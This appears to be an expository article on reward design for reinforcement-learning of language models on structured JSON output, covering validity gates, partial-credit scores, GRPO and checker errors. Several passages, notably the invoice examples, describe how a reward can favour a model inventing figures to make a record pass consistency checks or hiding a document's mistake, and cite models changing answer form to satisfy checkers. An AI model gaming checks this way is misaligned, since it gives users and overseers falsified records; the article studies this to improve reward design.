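# Hard validity checks and partial credit as rewards for training language models on structured outputs

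## Structured outputs and reinforcement learning from automatic checks

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of this text now goes to programs rather than people. Structured output is model output that a program must parse and use, such as a record that an accounting system stores, a query that a database runs, or a tool call, in which a software agent starts another program with arguments the model wrote.

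Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to produce structured output. The model generates outputs, a scoring rule assigns each a number (the reward), and training shifts the model towards outputs with higher rewards. For structured output, the scoring rule can be an ordinary program. It usually combines a pass-or-fail check that denies credit to any invalid output with a graded score that measures how much of a valid output is correct.

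### What a program needs from a model

The most common format is JSON, a text notation for records that pairs each field name with its value and lets records contain lists and other records. The receiving program first has to parse the text. A single missing bracket makes parsing fail, so the program gets no data even if the rest of the record is correct. The parsed record then has to fit a schema, a machine-readable description of the required fields and their types. An invoice total written out in words will parse, but a program that expects a number cannot use it in a sum.

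A record can fit its schema and still lack internal consistency, which is agreement among the parts of one output. If the lines of an invoice add up to 153 but the total reads 135, at least one figure is wrong, and a program cannot tell which from the schema. Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that JSON Schema, the standard language for writing such schemas, cannot express agreement between fields, so developers have to test for it with separate code after the model has finished.

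Failure rates vary widely between models. In August 2026, Verma gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a moderately strict schema in the prompt and validated 3,997 attempts, including retries. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 66.1% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 on 4.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 3.5%. The pooled failure rate was 28.2%, but Haiku produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. In many of these failures, Haiku had wrapped its JSON in the backtick marks that set off code in a chat window, which a strict parser rejects. When Verma removed the marks, fewer than half of the wrapped outputs passed, and most of the others also broke a limit on the length of a field. Verma's checks for agreement between fields recorded no failures, but this is weak evidence that models are consistent, because outputs that failed an earlier test never reached those checks.

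Larger schemas are harder to satisfy. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, a 369-field schema for company financial reports, and none produced a valid output, though these models are no longer the newest. On a schema for sports results with six levels of nesting, 90% of outputs were valid, and Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the number of fields and the length of the output predict failure better than depth does. Depth may still matter at deeper levels of nesting. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) found that validity fell from 98% to 20% once schemas reached seven levels, in usage logs from 2025 that were mostly of GPT-4o-mini. Some of the effect of field count is arithmetic. If a model got each field right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get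 every field right in 89% of records with 12 fields and in about 2% of records with 369.

The best figure for current systems on complex schemas comes from *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is a separate benchmark from ExtractBench. The most accurate system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of 100 documents without error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in the agent Codex, extracted 59. These rates describe hard cases, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted their synthetic documents until few or none of their pilot systems could extract them perfectly. They also work for the vendor of one of the products they tested, which is another reason for caution.

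That failure rate counts wrong values as well as invalid records, and a model can produce many of the first but few of the second. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found that, on text sources, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema but only 48.6% fully matched the reference answer. The comparison is strict (it counts "USA" as an error where the reference has "United States"), so the true gap is probably smaller. It is still large enough to explain why a reward needs more than a validity check, because a wrong value in a valid record passes undetected into the next system.

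### Training on scored samples

The obvious way to teach a model a format is to train it to reproduce correct examples, which requires a supply of them. For *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues collected about 40,000 schemas, on which GPT-4o, then a leading model, produced correct output 61.06% of the time. They tried to generate valid records for training with automatic JSON generators and by prompting models, but neither method worked at scale for the complex schemas. A program that checks a record is much easier to get than a valid record, so they let the model generate its own attempts and rewarded the better ones, with considerable success.

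The family of methods that does this is called policy gradient. "Policy" is the term for the model seen as a source of actions. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the output $y$ when its prompt is $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of that output. Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward over the outputs the model would generate. The oldest method, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

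$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over outputs sampled from the model, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. Each sample therefore contributes its own direction to the update, scaled by its reward.

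Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) give the short derivation in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The average reward is a sum over all possible outputs of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient of the sum is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This has far too many terms to compute. But $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs, which a handful of samples can estimate. The derivation never differentiates the reward, so the method suits structured output, where a parser that returns yes or no has no useful gradient.

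In this basic form the method is noisy. If every reward is positive, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled output, even when the output is poor, and good outputs gain only because their updates are larger. To fix this, we subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the usual reward for the prompt, so that outputs scoring above it become more likely and those below it less likely. This does not bias the gradient as long as $b$ does not depend on the particular output. The extra term averages to $b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

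Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ outputs, $y_1$ to $y_G$, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The advantage of output $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The advantage takes the place of the reward in the gradient. Its sign determines whether the update makes the output more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Strictly speaking, $\mu$ does depend on $y_i$, which is one of the outputs averaged, but the effect is harmless: $r_i - \mu$ is always $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the mean of the other rewards, so the gradient shrinks by a constant factor and keeps its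 direction. Dividing by $\sigma$ is a more consequential step, because it makes the advantage depend on how far apart the rewards in the group lie.

GRPO has two safeguards against changing the model too much. Clipping removes a token's contribution to the gradient once the update has moved its probability beyond a set ratio in the direction the advantage favours. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the model's token probabilities drift from those of a frozen reference copy, which helps preserve what the model could already do.

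Every token of an output receives the same advantage, so the advantage does not distinguish the parts of a record that raised the reward from the parts that lowered it. Training can separate their effects only statistically, over many groups.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from checking an output against something objective, such as a reference answer or a test suite. The main alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with GRPO and two rule-based rewards, one for correct answers and one for the required format. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models at this stage to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A rule is harder to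 exploit than a neural reward model, but a model can still satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose.

### An invoice and its reward

Suppose a model reads an invoice and emits a JSON record with 12 fields: the supplier, the date, the total, and a quantity, unit price and amount for each of three lines. The invoice lists 10 boxes of paper at 4.50, 4 toner cartridges at 12.00 and 2 chairs at 30.00. The amounts are 45.00, 48.00 and 60.00, and the total is 153.00.

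The record is valid if it parses, fits the schema, has in every line an amount equal to quantity times unit price, and has amounts that sum to the total. These tests together form a hard gate, or veto: a pass-or-fail check whose failure cancels all other credit. The score $s(y)$ is the share of the 12 fields that match a reference record, which a person has prepared and which, for now, contains no mistakes. The basic reward is then

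$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} f & \text{if } y \text{ is invalid} \\ s(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is valid} \end{cases}$$

The floor penalty $f$ is a fixed reward, either zero or negative, given to every output that fails the gate. If $f = 0$, an unreadable record gets the same reward as a valid one with every field wrong, and if $f$ is negative, the unreadable record gets less.

Rewards of this kind are used in practice. The blog post *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) works through one for extracting data from military press releases. The reward is zero if the output is not a JSON object, and otherwise it is the share of fields that match the reference. Its gate does not check consistency, so a record with contradictory figures would pass. Singh and colleagues grade models in their benchmark the same way, setting the accuracy scores to zero if an output does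 not parse or fit the schema. Real invoices are also longer than the one above. *STAGE* (2026), a paper on generating JSON from source documents, includes tests on 75 invoices for political advertising, with six header fields and a list of line items. The median invoice has 16 items of five fields each, and the longest has 392 items.

Now let the model sample a group of four records for the short invoice, with the floor penalty at zero.

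| Output | Contents | Correct fields | Valid | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything correct | 12 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| B | Wrong date | 11 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| C | First quantity read as 16, all else correct | 11 | No | 0.00 | −1.69 |
| D | First quantity read as 16, amount and total changed to fit | 9 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.21 |

The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.40. Outputs B and C each contain one wrong field, but C fails the gate because 16 times 4.50 is not 45.00. The update therefore lowers C's probability more strongly than it raises that of any other output in the group. Output D contains the same misreading as C and also replaces the correct amount and total with 72.00 and 180.00, which appear nowhere on the invoice. Because these changes make the arithmetic work, D is valid and the update makes it more likely.

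A single group can reinforce a mistake in one field, as the date shows. Outputs A, C and D have the right date, but their advantages sum to about −0.6 because C's large penalty applies to all its tokens, including the date. Output B has the wrong date and an advantage of about 0.6, so this group alone makes the wrong date more likely. Over many groups the effect should cancel out if date and arithmetic mistakes occur independently, because records with the right date will then earn more on average.

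Such averaging does not solve the problem with C and D. Whenever the model misreads a quantity, a record that copies the other figures correctly fails the gate, while one that adjusts them to match the mistake passes. The reward's designer wanted accurate records that a program could use. A model can raise its reward by producing them, but also by making its figures agree.

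## What a validity check tests, and the good outputs it rejects

Formally, the hard gate is a function $g(x,y)$ that returns 1 when the output passes and 0 when it fails. It usually consists of several smaller tests, or layers:

$$g(x,y) = g_{\text{parse}}(y)\; g_{\text{schema}}(y)\; g_{\text{consistency}}(y)\; g_{\text{execution}}(x,y)$$

An output must pass every layer, because a single zero makes the product zero. The layers run in order because each depends on the one before. A program cannot add up the amounts in a record that does not parse, for instance. In the invoice example, no layer needs the reference record, which affects only the graded score.

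### What each layer establishes

Parsing checks only that the text is complete, valid JSON, so an empty pair of braces passes. The schema can also require all 12 invoice fields, restrict prices and quantities to numbers, and rule out negative amounts. But checking a record against the schema doesn't compare it with the invoice. If the model puts the customer's name in the supplier field, the record still passes because the field contains text.

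The consistency check covers 10 of the 12 fields, all except the supplier and the date. A single wrong figure breaks at least one equation, so the check rejects every record with exactly one. It misses combinations of errors that still satisfy every equation, such as those in output D earlier, and it accepts a record in which every figure is zero.

Execution means giving the output to the program that will use it, or to a safe copy. A database runs the query, or a test suite runs the code. For the invoice, the accounting system could try to book the record, and would reject it if the supplier had no account or the date fell in a closed financial year. It would not detect a wrong supplier that had an account.

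When the output is a proposed solution to a problem, such as a timetable, a feasibility test checks whether it obeys the problem's rules. Those rules are in the prompt $x$, so the test needs $x$ as well as the output $y$. Even a perfect feasibility test covers only the rules that someone wrote down. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, gives the example of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

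### Gates in three published rewards

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving harmful help, spread over several turns of conversation. Before it answers the user, the model writes a JSON record with six fields, including a risk score from 1 to 5 and an action (allow, caution or decline). The gate has five conditions:

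- The record stands between its own tags and parses as JSON.
- All six fields are present.
- The response has an opening and a closing tag for the answer.
- The risk score is a whole number from 1 to 5.
- The JSON is well formed.

The last condition repeats part of the first, so the gate amounts to a parsing test and a simple schema.

Valid outputs earn three graded scores, each from −1 to 1. An output that fails the validity check gets −2 on all three, which puts it below the worst valid output. For one of the scores, a second language model judges the answer. The training program skips this step for invalid outputs, which saves computation. Without the tags, the judge would also have no clearly marked answer to evaluate.

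The gate does not check internal consistency, although the rule for it is exact. Risk scores of 1 and 2 require the action "allow", 3 requires "caution", and 4 and 5 require "decline". A record with a risk score of 5 and the action "allow" still passes. Miah and colleagues instead penalise the contradiction in one of the graded scores, which lowers the weighted total by 0.2. That total runs from −1 to 1, so a good answer to the user easily outweighs the penalty.

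*NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten kinds of optimisation problem, such as finding a short route through many cities. The main test is feasibility, meaning whether a solution obeys the problem's rules, which a program checks. A feasible solution earns up to 1, depending on how close it comes to the result of a conventional algorithm, and an infeasible one gets −1.5. The reward also adds 1 if the response ends with an answer in the required form and subtracts 1 if it does not. An infeasible solution in the right form therefore totals −0.5. It loses all credit for quality but keeps its credit for form, so the feasibility check is slightly weaker than a hard gate.

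Training raised the share of feasible solutions on the benchmark from 29.6% to 93.1%. Average quality, counting infeasible solutions as zero, rose from 14.6% to 46.6% of the conventional algorithm's result. Dividing average quality by the feasible share gives the quality of the feasible solutions alone, which was about 49% before training and 50% after. Most of the gain therefore came from producing feasible solutions more often rather than producing better ones. On planning problems, which include the route task, 98.2% of solutions were feasible, but their average quality was only about 29%. The quality of feasible solutions rose substantially only on problems that ask for a subset of items, from 57% to 84%. These ratios may understate the improvement, because the trained model also finds feasible solutions to harder problems that it previously failed.

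*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives two conflicting rules for rewarding a correct answer in the wrong format. Its reward for mathematics problems is 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus if the reasoning resembles an expert's solution. The model must also mark off its reasoning from its answer. In the pseudocode and implementation notes, a correct answer without this structure gets neither the 1 nor the bonus, because Zheng and colleagues consider it suspect. The formula for the reward is more lenient. It gives the correct answer its full reward and subtracts a small format penalty. Zheng and colleagues prove that, apart from the format penalty, a correct response never gets less than 1, but this proof holds only for the formula, not for the pseudocode.

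### Correct content that fails the gate

A false rejection is a good output that the checker marks as invalid. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing such checkers, measures the false rejection rate as the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects. For structured output, "correct" is hard to define because a record can contain the right values and still be useless to the program that receives it.

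A model may wrap a correct invoice record in backticks, known as a code fence. If the accounting system uses the same strict parser as the gate, the gate should reject the record, because it would have failed there too. If the accounting system removes the backticks before parsing, the gate penalises a record that would have worked. Accepting fences would not make every fenced record valid, since many in Verma's tests had other faults.

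On the longest invoice in the STAGE tests, a model could copy all 1,960 line-item values correctly but leave out one bracket and earn no reward under a hard validity check. The designer could give near misses a smaller penalty or use a program to add the bracket. If the missing bracket is the last character of the record, it can only go in one place, but elsewhere the correct position may be unclear. For example, suppose the supplier field contains a nested record with a name and an address, and the nested record's closing bracket is missing. A program that added a bracket at the end of the text would make the date, line items and total part of the supplier.

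Repair can also make an unfinished record look complete. If the model reaches its length limit after the second line of the invoice, closing the open brackets produces a record that parses but is missing the chairs. A schema that allows any number of lines might accept it. The consistency check would catch the missing line only if the model had already written the total, since the two remaining amounts add up to 93.00, not 153.00. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalising outputs that hit the limit acts as noise in the reward. Leaving such outputs out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

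In these cases the model could have written the same content in a form that passes, but it can't when the document itself is inconsistent. Suppose the supplier mistakenly printed a total of 135.00 on the invoice, and the reference record copies it as printed. The table shows three records the model might sample as one group, with a floor penalty of zero.

| Record | Correct fields | Valid | Reward | Advantage |
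|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy, total 135.00 | 12 | No | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| Total changed to 153.00 | 11 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Total 135.00, chairs changed to 21.00 each and 42.00 in all | 10 | Yes | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The faithful copy matches the reference in every field but gets the lowest reward. The update favours both records that hide the supplier's mistake, including the one with an invented price for the chairs. An accountant needs to know about the mistake before paying, but this gate trains the model to hide it. If the consistency rule does not allow for taxes, discounts and rounding, it can also penalise faithful copies of invoices that contain no mistake.

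Designers can fix this by changing the rule. The schema could have separate fields for the printed total and the sum of the lines, and the gate could require only the sum to agree with the amounts. Designers can find such cases before training by running the gate on the reference records, since a gate that rejects a correct record is wrong. The same check works for code. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Rajan had language models write new tests for coding tasks with weak test suites. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution.

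### How false rejection affects learning

The effect of a checker's errors on learning depends on whether they are random or follow from the form of the output. Suppose a checker gives accepted outputs a reward of 1 and rejected outputs 0, and that it rejects a random share $\rho$ of correct outputs but never accepts an incorrect one. Correct outputs then get an average reward of $1-\rho$, and incorrect outputs get 0. The difference is smaller than it would be without errors but has the same sign, so the average update is still in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but can lower final accuracy if training has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

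A parser rejects outputs for their form, which the model can change. Suppose the model samples four correct invoice records, two of them inside code fences, and the parser rejects the fenced ones. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. All four records contain the same values, so the effects on those values roughly cancel, and the update mainly makes code fences less likely. Over many such updates, the model's outputs narrow to the forms that the parser accepts.

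This narrowing does little harm if form and content are independent, but they may not be. A model might do better on the arithmetic if it first works through it in a sentence or two. In that case, a validity check that rejects any text outside the record makes the figures worse, because training suppresses the working.

Gupta and Joshi report two experiments in which models changed the form of their answers to satisfy the checker. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. In work by Chen and colleagues, a model learned to append a LaTeX box, which a common mathematics checker looks for. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that wrongly rejected answers across a whole domain of problems, and accuracy plateaued. The invoice with the wrong total is closer to this case, because the checker rejects a faithful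 record of it in any form.

### Measured rates and their cost

Most measurements come from mathematics, where a rule-based checker compares the model's final answer with a reference. Such a checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) examined several of these checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, at least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they also rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics. For general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. The share of correct answers rejected grew as the models became stronger, so a checker that works well early in training may limit the model's improvement later.

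Small details of a checker can greatly affect how many correct answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which Xin gave four checker configurations the same set of reference answers, rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

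*TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that the checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that were rejected, because it leaves out the correct answers the checker accepted. The main cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the model's answer or in the reference, which the rules could not match. *TinyV* adds a small language model that rechecks only the rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy after training from 51.82% to 54.46% in one comparison and made each training step about 6% slower. How often the small model wrongly accepts answers is not known.

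Rechecking a sample of the rejections can also show how often the checker is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) sends about 10% of them to a small language model and uses the estimated error rate to correct the gradient. When the researchers added artificial false rejections that depended on format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real checker's errors, the correction added only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward.

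A more accurate checker does not always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a trained checker far more accurate than the standard rule-based one, improved results by only 0.8 points when used as the reward. This may be because models learn to avoid the forms a weak checker rejects, so its errors do less harm over time.

These figures probably overstate the problem for JSON, because a prompt for structured output can include the whole schema, while a mathematics prompt rarely lists every notation the checker accepts. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

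### Strict format rules early in training

A strict validity check is most likely to do harm when the model seldom produces the required format. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The models were trained with GRPO on sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, using one of two rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The second also gave −1 to any response that broke a format rule, such as the requirement to put the final answer in a LaTeX box.

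With the format rule, Llama-3.1-8B soon wrote longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models cannot yet follow the format, so the penalty falls on correct attempts and discourages exploration. This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which followed the format from the start. The experiment also combines a strict rule with a negative floor penalty, so it cannot show which caused the damage.

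*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) suggests that a strict rule alone need not be harmful. Its reward is 1 if the text between two tags exactly matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer outside the tags gets nothing, so this is in effect a hard validity check with a minimum reward of zero, although the paper describes it as having no format component. With a carefully designed prompt, the base model often produced the right format from the beginning and soon did so reliably. The comparison is loose because the two projects differ in more than their rewards, but it suggests that the initial rate of valid outputs and the size of the penalty for invalid ones matter more than whether a format rule exists.

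The projects with stricter validity checks took steps to avoid this problem. Miah and colleagues first trained their model on 12,500 worked examples in the required form. Li and colleagues switched to a different version of their Qwen model after reinforcement learning on the original often led to formatting problems.

### The case for a strict gate

The simplest argument for a strict check is that the program downstream will reject the same outputs. If the accounting system cannot read a fenced record, rewarding one trains the model to produce unusable records. This argument does not justify rejecting outputs that the accounting system accepts. A designer can avoid both errors by using the same parser and clean-up steps in training and in production.

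Lenient parsing also removes the pressure to write clean output and can reward sloppy form by accident. Suppose a lenient gate accepts fences and the model samples two invoice records. The fenced one is perfect, and the bare one has a wrong date. Their rewards are 1.00 and 0.92, and with only two records in the group, their advantages are 1 and −1. The update makes the fence more likely because it happened to accompany the right date. Such accidents should cancel out over many groups, but the reward never penalizes the fence.

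Checkers that are too strict also tend to be safer than checkers that are too lenient. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* argues that false acceptances lead more directly to reward hacking because they give incorrect outputs a high reward. Training makes those outputs more common, whereas it makes falsely rejected ones rarer. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Rad and colleagues in which false acceptances did more harm even though the errors were random and the model could not exploit them. Rad and colleagues corrupted the reward for code generation with mixtures of errors that should have slowed learning equally. The final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference is small, but the risk grows when the model can learn to trigger the errors.

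Replacing a strict rule with a more lenient language-model judge can increase errors. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false-rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances, while a language model had a false-rejection rate of 16.2% and a false-acceptance rate of 33.6%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that such judges can score well on a fixed test set and still be vulnerable to reward hacking during training. It recommends using rules where they are both precise and complete, and combining rules with a model elsewhere.

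These arguments are strongest for parsing and schema checks, because the receiving program enforces both. They are weaker for internal consistency checks, where the designer of the reward often chooses the rule. For example, an accounting system may well accept an invoice with the wrong printed total and hold it for review. A check that rejects an output for accurately copying that total is then stricter than the program it is meant to protect.

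## Partial credit for outputs that are not fully correct

The graded score gives partial credit: a reward that rises with the degree of correctness. For a record with $K$ fields, the usual form is a weighted average:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, m_k(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Here $m_k(y)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well field $k$ matches the reference, and $w_k$ is that field's weight. The invoice score so far gives all 12 fields the same weight and sets $m_k$ to 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

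A higher score should mean that an output is closer to being useful. For an invoice, this could depend on how little work the record takes to correct, or how little harm it does if nobody corrects it. If the scores rank two records in the wrong order, training favours the worse one. Even a tiny difference in score matters, because in a GRPO group of two, the higher-scoring output gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference is.

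### Equal weights on the invoice

Suppose the gate does not check consistency, as in the press-release reward described earlier, and the model samples two records of the short invoice. One has a misplaced decimal point in the total, which reads 1,530.00. The other misspells the supplier's name and gives a date one day late.

| Record | Correct fields | Score, equal weights | Score, total weighted 5 |
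|---|---|---|---|
| Total 1,530.00 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Supplier misspelt, date one day late | 10 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

With equal weights, the record with the wrong total scores higher, although it could lead the company to overpay by 1,377.00. The other record would probably cause at most a short search for the right supplier. If the misspelling were that record's only mistake, the two would tie. Giving the total a weight of 5 and every other field a weight of 1 puts the records in the right order.

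The designer could also give credit for near misses within a field. A 20-character supplier name with one letter missing is 95% right by character count, which is a fair measure of how easily a person could recognise it. The same measure is misleading for amounts. A total of 135.00 matches 153.00 in four of its six character positions, but it is the wrong amount. It therefore makes sense to score names by similarity and require an exact match for amounts.

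Exact matching gives both a blank field and a wrong value a score of zero. If the schema allows blanks, a guess can only raise the score, so training encourages the model to guess. An accountant would often prefer a blank, which shows that someone needs to check the invoice. To discourage guessing, a designer could give a blank a small positive score or a wrong value a negative one.

### Form, reference and behaviour

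Graded scores can be based on an output's form, such as whether it parses or contains the required fields. They can also be based on how much it has in common with a known correct answer, or on what happens when a program executes the output.

*ReEx-SQL* (2025) trains models to write SQL, the standard language for database queries. Its reward gives credit for following a template, using the same tables and columns as a reference query, running without an error, and returning the same result as the reference.

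Giving an output credit for matching a reference can conflict with giving it credit for what it does. Suppose a user asks how many invoices are for more than 100, and the reference query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM invoices WHERE total > 100`. The table compares two attempts by their Jaccard similarity to the reference, which is the number of distinct adjacent word pairs an attempt shares with the reference, divided by the number of distinct pairs found in either query.

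| Condition in the attempted query | Jaccard similarity | Same result as the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| `total >= 100` | 0.56 | Only if no invoice is for exactly 100 |
| `NOT total <= 100` | 0.36 | Always |

The faulty query looks more like the reference than the correct one does. Executing both and comparing their results would rank the correct query higher, provided the test database contains an invoice for exactly 100. Otherwise, the faulty query's result would match the reference's by accident.

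The choice of formula also determines whether a query loses credit for including unnecessary tables. ReEx-SQL divides the number of tables and columns the query shares with the reference by the number in the reference, so unnecessary tables don't affect the score. Jaccard similarity divides by the number that appear in either query, so each unnecessary table lowers the score.

### Scores for JSON records

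Lu and colleagues developed Schema Reinforcement Learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at JSON. They considered using validity alone as the reward but judged it too sparse, because one misplaced character makes a whole record invalid. If every attempt in a group fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group.

Their validator instead sets each output's reward to the share of its tokens that are correct. If the text does not parse, the validator splits it at the error and pads it with control characters so that it can still check the rest. A long invoice that lacks one bracket could then keep most of its reward.

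This score gives credit for form only. In the main tasks of SchemaBench, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built from their schemas, the model can produce any record that fits a given schema, so there is no source document to check the values against. The score would not distinguish a correct invoice total from an incorrect one. Counting tokens also gives long fields more influence than short ones, and a model could dilute an error by adding valid text. Five bad tokens reduce the reward by 5% in a 100-token record but by only 0.5% in a 1,000-token record.

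The full method outperformed supervised training, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. The table shows the share of correct outputs on SchemaBench for LLaMA-3.1 8B.

| Task | Before training | Supervised training | Schema Reinforcement Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex schemas | 64.26 | 74.56 | 90.48 |
| Custom formats described in words | 33.07 | 46.64 | 78.67 |
| Strings with special characters | 12.02 | 60.58 | 69.86 |
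| Overall | 36.45 | 60.59 | 79.67 |

The smaller LLaMA-3.2 3B scored 56.48 overall after supervised training and 72.50 after Schema Reinforcement Learning. These gains do not isolate the effect of partial credit, because the method also adds a reward model's judgement to the validator's score and trains the model to write comments that reason about each field before giving its value, a technique Lu and colleagues call Thoughts of Structure.

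An ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time, gives a better estimate. Lu and colleagues trained the 3B model on 10,000 samples in each setting. It scored 28.51 before training and 31.15 after training with a pass-or-fail reward. Replacing that reward with the token-share validator raised the score to 35.59. Keeping the pass-or-fail reward and adding Thoughts of Structure raised it to 44.89. The reasoning comments therefore added about three times as much to the score as partial credit did.

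Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training also did not reliably extend to tool calls. On the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool use, the 8B model scored 70.10 after reinforcement learning and 52.69 after supervised training. The 3B model, however, scored 57.00 after reinforcement learning and 64.10 after supervised training.

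Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, add up separate terms for different qualities of a record:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{valid}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{struct}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The terms work as follows:

- $R_{\text{valid}}$ is 1 if the JSON parses.
- $R_{\text{struct}}$ is 1 if all the required keys (field names) are present.
- $R_{\text{format}}$ is up to 0.8 for putting the record in a code fence marked as JSON.
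- $R_{\text{correct}}$ measures how far the content overlaps with the reference, from 0 to 1.
- $R_{\text{length}}$ is −0.1 if the output is too short or too long.

The maximum reward is 2.9, of which content contributes only 0.5. An invoice record in a code fence, with every key present and every value invented, would earn 2.4. The fence earns up to 0.4, which makes sense only if the receiving program removes fences before parsing.

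Hu and Wu observed that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned valid syntax in the first 100 training steps and improved its content more slowly afterwards. They attribute this to the larger weights on form. Group comparison may also explain the later phase. Once every record in a group has perfect form, the form terms add the same amount to each reward and cancel out, so the advantages depend only on the small content term.

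Their ablation used the same model and a set of recipes, with results averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Valid JSON (%) | Structural accuracy (%) | Content accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Without $R_{\text{valid}}$ | 68.3 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Without $R_{\text{struct}}$ | 90.5 | 45.6 | 85.0 |
| Without $R_{\text{format}}$ | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |

Removing a reward term mainly damages the quality it measures. Without $R_{\text{struct}}$, the model wrote valid JSON that left out required keys. Content accuracy hardly changed in any of these runs, but none of them removed the content term, $R_{\text{correct}}$, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed.

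*Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) uses two scores to compare each record with a reference. The first is the number of fields with the correct value divided by the number of distinct fields across both records. The second is the length of the shorter record divided by the length of the longer. The reward is the average of the two scores, rounded to one decimal place, or zero if the text does not parse.

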